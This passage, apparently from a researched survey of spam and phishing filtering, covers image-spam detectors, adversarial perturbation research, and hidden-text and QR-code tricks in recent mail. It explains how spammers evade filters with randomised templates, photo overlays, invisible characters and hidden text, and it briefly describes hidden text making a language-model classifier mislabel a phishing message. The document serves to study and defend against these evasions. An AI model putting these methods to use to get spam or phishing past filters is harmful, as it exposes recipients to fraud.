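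A damaged file still has to open in the recipient's mail program, which limits how much a spammer can damage it. Spammers also don't always know that they need to make a change, even an easy one. The MIME boundary that identified one mailing program stayed in use long after SpamAssassin published a rule against it. A spammer who rents such a program may never look at the metadata it writes.

### Colors, textures and shapes

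Mehta and colleagues looked for evidence in the picture itself. They reasoned that spammers make their pictures on a computer, while many pictures in legitimate mail are photographs, which have smoother color transitions and a different texture.

Their program first shrank each picture to 100 by 100 pixels. This removed most random specks and made small shifts and differences in size harder to notice, so part of the spammer's randomisation disappeared before the analysis began. The program then measured the following:

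- **Color**, including how often each of 64 colors occurred and whether pixels of the same color formed large patches or lay scattered.
- **Texture**, such as how abruptly brightness changed between pixels at various distances.
- **Shape**, such as how elongated the content was and in which direction it ran.

An SVM trained on these measurements was about 98% accurate, and still more than 95% accurate when trained on only a tenth of the pictures. Using larger pictures of 400 by 400 pixels raised accuracy above 99.6% but made the analysis much slower.

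Mehta and colleagues present the 98% as an improvement of more than six points over Dredze and colleagues' work, but the two methods did about equally well on the personal spam. The groups also used different legitimate pictures, which Mehta and colleagues acknowledge can change the result considerably.

Their own 5,373 legitimate pictures included photographs, company logos, cartoons, wallpapers and emoticons, some of them with text. A filter that has mainly learned to tell photographs from lettering will do well on such a collection, but it may struggle in an office where people send one another charts, screenshots and scanned letters. Older filters that judged pictures by their appearance often mistook legitimate ones for spam. Wang and colleagues cite one that caught about 85% of spam pictures but misjudged about 15% of legitimate ones, and another that caught 81% and misjudged 1%.

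A spammer can evade this kind of filter by putting the advertisement on top of a photograph, as Mehta and colleagues foresaw. This takes more effort than editing metadata, because somebody has to design a new template and check that the words stand out against the background. But the text can stay just as easy to read, and an attractive photograph might even help the advertisement.

### Recognizing copies of a known picture

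Making templates was the part of image spam that needed human work, and Wang and colleagues designed a filter that made each template less useful. Once another method, such as a trap address, a header check or a user report, had identified one picture as spam, their system looked for pictures that resembled it, rather than for features of spam pictures in general.

The system describes each picture in three ways, each of which is a short list of numbers:

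- The *color* filter counts how much of the picture falls into each of 64 color ranges.
- The *wavelet* filter reduces the picture to shades of gray and keeps 16 numbers that describe its coarse pattern of light and dark.
- The *edge* filter counts how many edges run in each of 36 directions.

The color filter calculates the distance between two pictures by adding up the differences in the proportion of each color. In an invented example, a spammer sends the Harrow Tin share tip as a picture that is 90% white and 10% black. A second copy has gray specks, so it is 88% white, 10% black and 2% gray. The distance between the two is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If the spammer instead replaces the white background with yellow, the distance is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, although a person sees the same advertisement.

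The filter also needs a limit on how different a copy may be and still count as spam. Wang and colleagues based this limit on legitimate pictures rather than on variations in past spam, because spammers keep changing their methods, while the appearance of legitimate pictures changes much less over time. For each known spam picture, the system finds the most similar of 100,000 legitimate pictures and uses the distance to that picture as the limit. If the legitimate picture nearest to the share tip is 0.50 away, the filter catches the speckled copy but lets the yellow one through.

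The researchers tested the system on their 178 batches of spam pictures. They marked one picture from a batch as spam and counted how many of the others the system recognized. They measured false positives on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

| Rule for marking a picture as spam | Spam pictures detected | Photographs marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Color filter only | 84.7% | 0.087% |
| Wavelet filter only | 82.3% | 0.024% |
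| Edge filter only | 81.6% | 0.064% |
| Any one of the three | 96.1% | 0.17% |
| Two of the three | 88.9% | 0.0007% |
| All three | 63.6% | 0% |

When two of the three filters had to agree, the system marked 72 of the 10 million photographs as spam, compared with more than 17,000 when one filter was enough. A photograph may have the same colors as a share-tip image, but it will rarely also have similar edges or a similar pattern of light and dark. Voting also helps against randomisation, because changing the background from white to yellow may get an image past the color filter but does not move the edges.

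The 72 mistakes come from only 178 batches, and each spam picture added to the database is another that a legitimate picture could match by mistake. In their speed tests, the researchers assumed a database of 10,000 known spam pictures. If each of those caused as many mistakes as the ones in the experiment, the rate would be about 0.04%, or one photograph in 2,500. Flickr photographs are also easy to tell apart from advertisements. The experiment did not include a collection of price lists or presentation slides, which look much more like share tips.

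The vote worked well against the most common kinds of randomization. It detected 96.4% of pictures in batches where spammers had only shifted the template, 97.4% where they had also added dots, and all of them where they had only changed the size or added a bar along the edge. It detected only 63.7% of a group of 240 pictures in which spammers had shifted the template, drawn lines in random colors, and varied the color and typeface of the letters. This group accounted for most of the pictures that the system missed.

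Spammers could easily have evaded the filter more often, because a program can vary colors and typefaces without supervision, and the new ones can be as easy to read as the old. Most had not tried, because shifting an image by a few pixels was enough to defeat the exact signatures then in use. The 88.9% detection rate was therefore measured against spammers who had never faced this filter, the same problem that Cormack saw in tests on archived mail. Spammers have to keep the message readable, which limits how much they can distort the letters far more than how much they can change the colors.

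The filter cannot recognize a template it has not seen, so each new one gets through until another method identifies a copy. A spammer could stay ahead by replacing the template often enough, but making new templates is the work that spammers were trying to avoid. Cosoi reported that a really new picture appeared only about once a day. At that rate, a filter that learned each one within an hour could catch its copies for the rest of the day.

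Speed therefore matters, and the system was fast enough to use on ordinary mail. All three filters together took less than 50 milliseconds to check an average picture on a computer of the time. The description of one spam picture took up 476 bytes, so mail servers could easily have shared these descriptions with each other.

Mehta and colleagues also built a near-duplicate detector. It shrinks each picture, describes it as a mixture of four regions, each with its own position, colors and texture, and groups similar pictures together. A new picture gets the label of the nearest group. In a test on 1,004 of the Princeton pictures, the method put 24% in the wrong group, or less than 16% when the researchers specified the number of groups. Many of these errors don't affect filtering, because a spam picture placed in the wrong spam group is still labeled spam. Like Wang and colleagues' system,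 the method did poorly on pictures unlike any it had been trained on.

### Treating the noise as evidence

The detectors described so far try to work despite the spammer's distortion. A group at the University of Cagliari, which had also carried out the SpamAssassin experiment, suggested looking for the distortion itself. Roli, Fumera and Pillai, in *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, compare this to noticing an intruder because of a suspicious camouflage. The filter can detect an attempt to make the words unreadable to a machine without reading them.

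Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, proposed two measurements for detecting obscured text. OCR software usually starts by converting a picture to pure black and white and separating the characters. One measurement detects characters that break apart or run together at that stage, and the other detects specks and lines that interfere with them. In *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007), the same researchers reported a preliminary test on their own collection of spam pictures. Fumera, Roli and colleagues (2008) later found that adding such measurements to a classifier based on general image features improved its results on pictures from real spam and legitimate mail. Gargiulo and Sansone (2008), in *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam*, ran OCR on each picture and treated garbled output as a sign that someone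 had deformed the text.

Text filters already treated disguised spellings such as "V1agra" as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming warned in 2006 that spammers who overused image tricks could give themselves away just as easily.

Measuring the distortion in an image's text is harder for spammers to evade than checking metadata. Removing the distortion lets OCR read the text again, while adding more makes the distortion easier to detect and the text harder for customers to read. A spammer could look for a distortion that breaks OCR but resembles something legitimate, such as handwriting or the texture of a photograph. But legitimate faxes and poor scans also contain broken and noisy text. A filter that treats noise as proof of spam would block some of them, so the measurement works better as one score among several.

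### Comparing the detectors

Each group tested on its own legitimate images, and often its own spam, so the published percentages cannot be used to rank the filters. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) therefore tested several of the methods on the same public collections.

Mehta and colleagues had made a smaller comparison of this kind. On the Princeton pictures, their classifier for colors, textures and shapes did slightly better than their near-duplicate detector, and OCR did much worse than both. Their OCR test was crude, since it marked a picture as spam if the software found more than two characters, whatever they were. That rule was about 80% accurate, but accuracy fell below 65% when the researchers required more than five characters. A stricter rule cannot create new false positives, so accuracy must have fallen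 because the rule missed spam pictures in which the software had found only three to five characters. Spammers had evidently made the text in those pictures almost unreadable to OCR.

The near-duplicate detector and the classifier also do different jobs, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. A service that receives thousands of copies of each picture benefits most from detecting copies, while a small office may receive only one and have nothing to compare it with unless it shares data with others. The classifier can judge that one copy, but it mistakes more legitimate pictures for spam than the detector does.

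Later research seldom tested these filters on new spam. *Phishing Image Spam Classification Research Trends*, a review of more than 50 articles from 2006 to 2020, found that the most common sources of pictures were still personal collections, Dredze and colleagues' data and SpamArchive, and the most common features were still metadata and simple visual measurements. Accuracy on these collections can keep rising, but it doesn't show how a spammer would respond to the filters.

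### Distorted text and today's models

In 2006, spammers exploited OCR software's need to separate letters before recognizing them. A line through a word or a speckled background could prevent that separation, leaving the software little chance of recognizing the letters. The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, neural networks that take both pictures and text as input, do not depend on separating the letters first, and they can use the surrounding words to make sense of an unclear one. They can usually read the tilted, wavy and speckled lettering that defeated the older programs, as long as a person can read it without much effort.

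A filter also needs less of the text than the customer does. Someone who wants to buy shares in Harrow Tin has to copy the ticker "HRWT" exactly, and a model may well misread such a meaningless string when the letters are unclear. But "now $0.40, buy Monday" is enough to identify a share tip. To hide the offer from the model, a spammer would have to blur the ordinary words too, which are the ones that persuade the reader. Unless the spammer uses pixel changes computed to cause errors in a particular model, distortion strong enough to hide the whole message would probably drive away most customers.

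Distortion can still protect a picture from a filter that does not run such a model on it. Running a large model on every attachment takes far more computation than comparing signatures, so a mail service has the same reason as in 2006 to save the more demanding check for doubtful messages. The spammer's best chance is then to make the rest of the message look so ordinary that the filter never runs the model on the picture.

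Roli and colleagues quoted a worry from the *Guardian* in January 2007 that computers able to read spam images would also let spammers solve CAPTCHAs. That same year, Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers were already getting people to solve CAPTCHAs and using the solutions to open thousands of email accounts. Some of these people were paid, and others did not know what they were helping with.

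## Why spam images are built from scratch and not perturbed

Spammers distorted their images so heavily that anyone could see it. Much of the later research on fooling image classifiers instead concerns changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers take an image that a classifier labels correctly and slightly alter its pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. They call such a limited change to an existing input a *perturbation*, and the original input the *starting point*. Spammers do not work this way, which raises the question of how much the research on perturbations contributes to security.

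### The standard problem

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the rules that most of this research follows. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data the classifier was built for, and looks for the most harmful change within a fixed limit:

choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), provided that the size of δ is less than ε

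Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label, δ is the change to the pixels, and ε is the limit on the size of that change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Researchers measure the size of δ as the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the geometric distance between the original and changed images.

An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel increases the loss. Suppose a classifier scores a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lightens all the others by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2.0. The effects of good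 words also add up, but a spammer can add only so many to a message, while a picture has thousands of pixels to adjust. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often behave like this sum when the changes are small.

To test a defence, researchers run the search on many images and report how often it succeeds. The search is approximate, so a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the search was poor. Later studies found that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

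The usual measures of the size of a change to an image also match human vision poorly. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it counts as a large change. Spammers most commonly vary their templates by shifting them a few pixels, which would therefore exceed the limit on changes in the standard problem.

### Five kinds of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

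| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | No convincing real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
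| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Email spam, including image spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Spam belongs to the class that corresponds to the payload constraint. Someone pirating a boxing match has to show that particular match, whereas a spammer can use any picture that delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real spam image and say that the idea of a starting point does not apply to it, because the spammer made the whole picture to avoid detection.

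"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a product or service that could be attacked only with an indistinguishable change, and found none. In several cases a subtler attack would have helped, for instance by staying undetected for longer, but an obvious one could still succeed. Its best-known example is a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. A subtle alteration takes expertise to compute and may not work on the road, while anybody can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

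### Why a spammer starts with a blank canvas

Gilmer and colleagues deal with image spam in a few sentences, but the way spammers work provides a fuller argument.

A spammer is free to choose the picture. If the filter catches a black-on-white tip for Harrow Tin, the invented share from earlier, the spammer can design a different picture or promote a different share. A spammer hired to advertise one pharmacy has to keep the offer but can still draw it in many ways. Making invisible changes to a legitimate picture would not help, because nobody could read an invisible advertisement. A spammer who made only such changes would have to start from a spam picture, probably one that the filter already catches.

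Limiting how much an image differs from an original matters only if someone can compare the two. The recipient of a share tip never sees an original and normally gets only one copy, so they can't tell whether a speckled background was clean in an earlier version.

Readers also tolerate quite ugly images. People watching the pirated boxing match accept a cropped picture because they want to see the fight. A reader tempted by cheap pills is also willing to overlook flaws, but is less committed and may lose interest if the picture looks too strange. The spammer therefore has to keep the image legible and appealing, and neither quality depends on how many pixels differ from some other picture.

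The spammer usually can't see the filter's weights, and so can't calculate a gradient. This is the weakest part of the argument, because SpamAssassin's rules are public and the experiments on Hotmail mail showed that an attacker can learn a lot about a filter from test messages alone. But a spammer who has learned what the filter reacts to can use that knowledge in a new design just as well as in a tiny change to an old one.

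Finally, a new design costs little per message, because a spammer can send millions of copies from one template. Spammers would switch to computed perturbations only if these were cheaper or worked much better.

### Are randomised copies perturbations?

Spammers routinely altered a template image to produce randomised copies. They did this to make each copy unique, whereas a perturbation is meant to change the classifier's output.

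Any change to an image defeats an exact signature, so a program can add random dots without any information about the filter. The standard attacker has to find a particular change, because most random changes of the same small size don't alter the classifier's answer. The Princeton near-duplicate detector catches any picture within a certain distance of a known spam image, so the spammer has to change the image by more than that distance. Unlike the standard attacker, who has to keep the change small, the spammer can make it as large as he likes as long as the image stays legible.

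The template itself is harder to classify. A spammer tilts and bends a line of text until OCR misreads it, and the result could be called a heavily perturbed version of the clean text, but only in the sense that any picture is an altered version of some other picture. Gilmer and colleagues suggest it is more useful to ask whether the visible distance from the starting point matters to the attack. For the bent share tip it doesn't, because the spammer never sends the clean version and gains nothing by staying close to it.

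By the same test, some attacks on text do have a starting point. Lowd and Meek's spammer started with an ideal advertisement and wanted to change as few words as possible, because each change could make it less persuasive. Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism earlier spam research that limits the number of changes for a realistic reason like this one.

### A perturbation for every spam image

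In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) tried the standard perturbation methods on spam images. They knew of no spammer who had used perturbations, but considered it inevitable that some eventually would.

Phung and Stamp targeted two kinds of neural network from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection* (2022), which first appeared in a journal in 2020. One was a multi-layer perceptron, a basic network that treats the picture as a list of numbers. The other was a convolutional network, which detects small patterns across the picture. Phung and Stamp trained each network on two collections. The first had 928 spam and 830 legitimate images. The second had 810 spam and 784 legitimate images, and its makers had laid the spam over natural pictures to make it harder to recognise.

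They compared four published attacks and preferred the *universal perturbation*, a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker computes once and adds to every picture. They then developed a combined attack that blends four legitimate pictures, exaggerates the features that the network associates with legitimate mail, and lays the result over the parts of the spam picture that least affect the network's output. The attack then adds the universal perturbation on top. The table shows each network's accuracy on the attacked images.

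| Network and collection | One-step gradient attack | Universal perturbation | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, first collection | 95.2% | 98.7% | 72.2% |
| Convolutional, first collection | 36.2% | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Perceptron, second collection | 69.7% | 94.3% | 78.7% |
| Convolutional, second collection | 82.8% | 8.4% | 23.7% |

The universal perturbation sharply reduced the accuracy of the convolutional networks but hardly affected the perceptrons. The combined attack affected the networks more evenly and lowered average accuracy to 56%, compared with 63% for the universal perturbation, but it did less damage to the network that the universal perturbation had affected most. Phung and Stamp report only that each network's accuracy before the attack was within about 7% of the earlier study's results, so the exact loss is unknown. That study's convolutional network was 99%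 accurate on real spam images and 68% accurate on the harder collection.

The attack assumed considerable knowledge of the filter. Phung and Stamp computed the perturbations on substitute networks and then tested them on the originals, as an attacker without the original weights would have to do. But the substitutes were trained on the same images as the originals and had the same design, apart from added layers that shrank the images. A spammer attacking Gmail would know neither the design nor the training data, and the experiment does not show how well the perturbations would work against a network that differed in both.

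A spammer would also have little need for perturbations. The 68% figure suggests that laying an advertisement over a natural picture already makes detection much harder, and anyone with image-editing software can do that. The evidence is mixed, though, since the networks still recognised at least 75% of the images when Phung and Stamp used their natural overlays alone. Perturbing the picture also doesn't affect a filter's other checks, which let SpamAssassin catch most spam whose pictures defeated OCR.

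Randomising each copy would also make perturbation harder. According to Phung and Stamp, an attacker cannot transform a picture after adding the perturbation, so the spammer would have to vary each copy first and perturb it afterwards. Their combined method took about five seconds per picture, or 58 days for a million pictures on one computer. A botnet could share the work, and adding a ready-made universal pattern is much faster. But a filter could learn to recognise a pattern that appears in every copy, and Phung and Stamp planned to study whether a defender could predict the perturbation and subtract it.

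### What attackers do in practice

The best field evidence comes from phishing websites. A phishing page imitates a real one that the victim may know well, and *DeltaPhish* (2017), a study of phishing detection, points out that changing the page's appearance tends to weaken the scam. Phishers are therefore the criminals most likely to need changes that people overlook, which makes their pages a demanding test of the argument.

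In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved perturbations computed from gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to compare web pages with those of known brands. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority did not resemble anything in the detector's training data.

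The researchers examined 100 of the other pages and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20, left out the company's name in 16 and used patterned backgrounds in 8. Some pages combined several tricks, and the researchers said all the tricks had been known for decades.

This does not prove that nobody computes gradients, and the researchers' own answer to that question was "We cannot prove it (yet)". Nobody can tell from a blurred logo whether the phisher meant to fool a detector or just copied a poor image. The sample would also miss really effective perturbations. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind blocks pages that closely resemble a brand's page, passes those that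 resemble none, and sends the uncertain ones to human experts. A really effective perturbation would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach the experts.

A larger study avoids this gap by starting from pages that people had reported as phishing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on about 451,000 phishing sites collected between 2021 and 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Here too they found simple changes, such as removing the logo, changing its color or writing "facebook" in capitals. Other changes exploited how a detector works, for example by leaving out the login form it looks for. The researchers had retrained the detectors themselves, so the phishers cannot have aimed at these exact versions, and some failures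 were probably accidental.

Ji and colleagues also attacked the detectors with computed perturbations of logos. The perturbations worked, often even on detectors they weren't designed for, but phishers have easier ways to evade the same detectors.

### How much oddity victims accept

Two studies tested whether the tricks that fool a detector also put off its users. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector. The participants did not know the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the poor ones they were shown, but a few well-made pages deceived nearly everyone.

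In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues compared altered pages with ordinary phishing pages. They told their 470 participants to look out for phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual.

| Phishing pages shown | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| With typing errors added | 85% |
| With extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |
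| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Participants usually noticed spelling mistakes but hardly ever noticed a replaced background. Only three of the 89 explanations that the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. An attacker can therefore change a large share of the pixels without the victim noticing, even when the victim knows the brand.

The real evasive pages deceived people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for unaltered pages, or about a quarter fewer victims. The tricks may not account for all of the difference, because the two groups of pages came from different collections and did not cover the same brands. A spammer advertising pills does not have to imitate a particular company, so the spam can probably look odder than a phishing page and still work.

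### Searching without gradients

Some researchers, for example in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), object that the absence of gradients proves little, because an attacker can search for a weakness without them. The paper's main attack uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, tries many of them and keeps the best. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow the same procedure but pick the changes at random. Lowd and Meek's spammer similarly needed only the filter's verdicts.

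How practical this is depends on the system around the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including floods of test messages. Few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. The verdict also takes time and depends on several layers, so the attacker learns little about any one of them. Anyone testing a mail filter faces similar problems.

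Evading a filter also takes human time, as well as test messages. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the winners apparently kept their query count low by spending more of their own time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences of this kind at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and none measured human effort.

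*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly concludes that the most practical attacks on systems that detect network intrusions are simple changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor test queries. It also repeats the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients, but it does not include a new survey of attacks.

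### The case for studying perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to stop presenting work on perturbations as security research unless they could name a realistic attacker. They did not want researchers to abandon the subject. Small changes that cause large errors reveal something about how neural networks work, whether or not an attacker uses them.

Four of the paper's five authors argued that a defence which makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images also makes it less secure, because an attacker can submit ordinary images until one gets through. The fifth, Ian Goodfellow, replied that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. A one-step gradient attack finds errors so reliably that it may be worth accepting more mistakes on ordinary images to prevent them. In a test of one pair of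 models against a ten-step attack, the defence was worthwhile if attackers using that attack were present at least 7.1% of the time. Nearly half of all email is spam, but the 7.1% threshold applies only to attackers who use the ten-step attack.

Perturbations are also convenient to study. In the standard problem, a slightly altered picture keeps the label of the original, so a computer can check millions of attacks without a person labeling the pictures. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally proposed this as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a short commentary, suggests that the subject became popular because one equation defines it and researchers don't need expertise in any application. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) compares this to looking for a lost key only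 under the streetlight.

So far the solutions have not carried over well. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest known defence for pictures of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the standard rules. When they changed only the background and left the digit perfectly readable, the defended classifier got every picture wrong. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across each digit, without using any information about the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Spammers were already drawing random lines across their text in early 2006.

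### A contest without a limit on changes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with rules closer to the spammer's situation. Defenders would submit a program that distinguishes birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture, including altered images, photographs and drawings made from scratch. An attack would succeed if human judges unanimously agreed that the picture showed a bird and the program confidently labelled it a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

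An image built from scratch has no original to take its label from, so people have to look at every successful attack to label it. That is why the organisers chose a question with such an obvious answer. Whether a message is spam is often less clear, as the disagreements among Hotmail's volunteers showed.

The contest was also harsher than spam filtering in some respects. Attackers would get the complete program, and a single confident mistake would break the defence, whereas a mail filter that misses one spam in a hundred is still very useful. But the program could decline to answer when unsure, as long as it correctly classified at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A mail filter has to put every message somewhere, and a service that set aside a fifth of legitimate mail would soon lose its users.

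### Playing more than once

Under the standard rules, the defender moves first and has to withstand every attack that might be invented later. A mail service can instead let a few copies of a new spam image through, learn from them and block the rest.

Whether retraining the filter works depends on how the attacker produces the images. If the method ignores the filter, for example by adding random dots, its output follows a fixed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can then collect examples and train a new filter on them, which is a significant advantage. But if the attacker calculates each image from the current filter's weights, retraining changes what the attacker sends next, and the collected examples soon go out of date. The moves in the 2004 game kept cycling for the same reason.

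Image spammers mostly built their images from scratch, and needed a new template whenever filters learned the old one. Under those conditions, a filter can be easy to defeat in theory and still be useful in practice. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to resist deliberate misspellings. It would still have made mistakes in the worst case, but it dealt with a trick spammers were using at the time.

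Brown and colleagues included repetition in their contest by publishing successful attacks every week and requiring each new defence to withstand all the earlier attacks. A mail service can similarly test each new filter against its archive of past campaigns. Repetition helps it much less against a criminal who sends one carefully made message to one company, because there may be no second copy to block.

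## Hidden text and QR codes in recent mail

Formatted email is written in HTML code, which a mail program renders as the message on the screen. Many filters skip rendering and extract the words straight from the code, so they may analyze something quite different from what the reader sees. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, call the two versions the "mail filter view" and the "recipient view".

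The payload constraint applies only to what the recipient sees. Hidden innocent words can't put off the reader, so a spammer can add as many as the filter will process. Betts and colleagues point out that this also makes test messages more useful, because a spammer can try many versions on monitored inboxes without changing the visible advertisement.

### Text that only the filter reads

Spammers were already hiding good words in white text on a white background in 2003. Today they can also use style code to hide text in many other ways, such as making it transparent, shrinking it to nothing or placing it beyond the edge of the screen. Security companies call this "hidden text salting", a term that dates back at least to *Anticipating Hidden Text Salting in Emails* (Lioma et al., 2008).

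The invented filter from the first section gives "Cheap watches, order today" a score of 5.5 and blocks anything above 4.6. If the spammer hides twenty words in the message that each lower the score as much as "meeting" does, the score drops to −6.5, or a 0.15% probability of spam. The spammer can also put invisible characters inside the four suspicious words. The filter then finds only fragments it has no data on, and the score falls to the prior of 0.4, just as it would if the words were in a picture.

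In January 2025 Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells mail filters, reported an increase in hidden text during the second half of 2024. One phishing message had invisible characters between the letters of "Wells Fargo", and another had them between the letters of "Norton LifeLock". These characters can keep a filter from recognizing the company's name and checking whether the message really came from that company.

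A third message imitated the American retailer Harbor Freight. Its visible text was in English, but it also contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's filter recorded its language as French. A filter that applies different rules to each language would then use the wrong ones. Cisco Talos does not say whether the wrong label got the message delivered.

Hidden text can also mislead a language model if the filter gives the model the raw code. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes a phishing message about an expiring password, which the small model GPT-4o mini correctly identified as a request for action. After the researchers added a little hidden text, the model classified it as an attempt to schedule a meeting. This is a single demonstration, and it says little about how often the trick would work. (Hiding instructions for the model to obey is a different attack.)

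### How common hidden text is

In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, researchers who do not sell filters, compared the code of 386 phishing messages with how each message appeared on screen. People had reported the messages to Signal Spam, a French reporting service, in 2024.

| Technique | Share of phishing messages |
|---|---|
| Main text in a picture | 47.0% |
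| Harmless plain-text version attached to a different HTML version | 21.0% |
| Hidden text that makes sense | 15.3% |
| Long hidden strings of random characters | 15.1% |
| Words split by HTML code | 4.1% |

The hidden text included news stories, Wikipedia passages and the wording of order confirmations. The technique in the second row exploits the option to send the same message in two formats, HTML and plain text. The mail program normally displays the HTML version, but a filter may read only the plain text.

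Pictures were far more common than hidden text, and none of the 181 messages that put their text in a picture had distorted lettering. Unlike the image spammers of 2006, many phishers apparently found that a clean picture was enough. SpamAssassin tended to give lower spam scores to messages that used pictures, at least in the configuration tested, and higher scores to those with badly broken HTML.

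Like the older spam archives, this sample leaves out messages that fooled everyone who read them. It also leaves out messages that filters had already stopped.

More recent figures come from companies that sell filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that the company detected more than a million messages between April and July 2026 that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. The messages contained hidden stories and project notes, with words such as "puppy", "training" and "book" to offset suspicious ones such as "rewards" and "expires". Barracuda adds that language models can write a different harmless story for every message at almost no cost, which lets spammers randomise text much as earlier spammers randomised images.

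Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a rise in phishing messages containing characters that computers process but screens do not display. Microsoft came across the rise while studying hidden instructions to language models. Detections increased sharply on February 9, 2026, and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Other layers of protection also identified most of these messages, so the invisible characters did little to help spammers evade detection.

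### Rendering the message before scoring it

A filter can counter these tricks by rendering the message first and scoring only the visible words. In the invented example, this removes the twenty hidden words, rejoins the split words, and returns the score to 5.5. The filter can also count the difference between the raw and rendered text as evidence of spam, much as older filters did with disguised spellings.

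*Identifying and Resolving Hidden Text Salting* (Moens, De Beer and colleagues, 2010) proposed analyzing the commands a program uses to draw a message and discarding any text the reader won't see. The alternative, running OCR on an image of the finished message, took a lot of computation in 2010. Unlike searching the code for known tricks, OCR doesn't require knowledge of how the spammer hid the text.

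That advantage matters because spammers have adapted to filters that look for hiding tricks. Barracuda found that spammers now hide the same text in several ways at once. If a filter recognizes and cancels one method, the others still keep the text hidden.

Hidden text alone doesn't show that a message is spam. Legitimate newsletters hide tracking images, and some contain separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which appears. Cisco Talos searched a month of mail from the summer of 2025 for common hiding methods and found them much more often in spam than in ham. But customers had reclassified all of this mail, presumably because they disagreed with the filter, so the proportions in ordinary mail may be different.

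A filter that renders a message also relies on the recipient seeing the same thing, which was uncertain for many messages in the archive that Betts and colleagues used. Of 3.3 million spam messages with HTML, 38% loaded pictures from the internet. The sender can replace such a picture after delivery, or show one version to the filter and another to the victim. Among the English messages left after further checks, 10% contained code that only certain Microsoft programs process, so their appearance could depend on the recipient's software. The researchers excluded both groups from their study, but a working filter has to classify them.

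### Why phishers adopted QR codes

A QR code is a square barcode that a phone camera can read, and it usually contains a web address. Image spammers in 2006 had to rely on readers to type out an address shown in a picture, but with a QR code the reader only has to point a phone at the screen.

The QR code still contains a link, but a filter that searches a message's text for links will not find it. Many of these messages also contain hardly any text, which leaves the word classifier little to score. A typical one tells an employee to scan the code to reset a password or renew a login.

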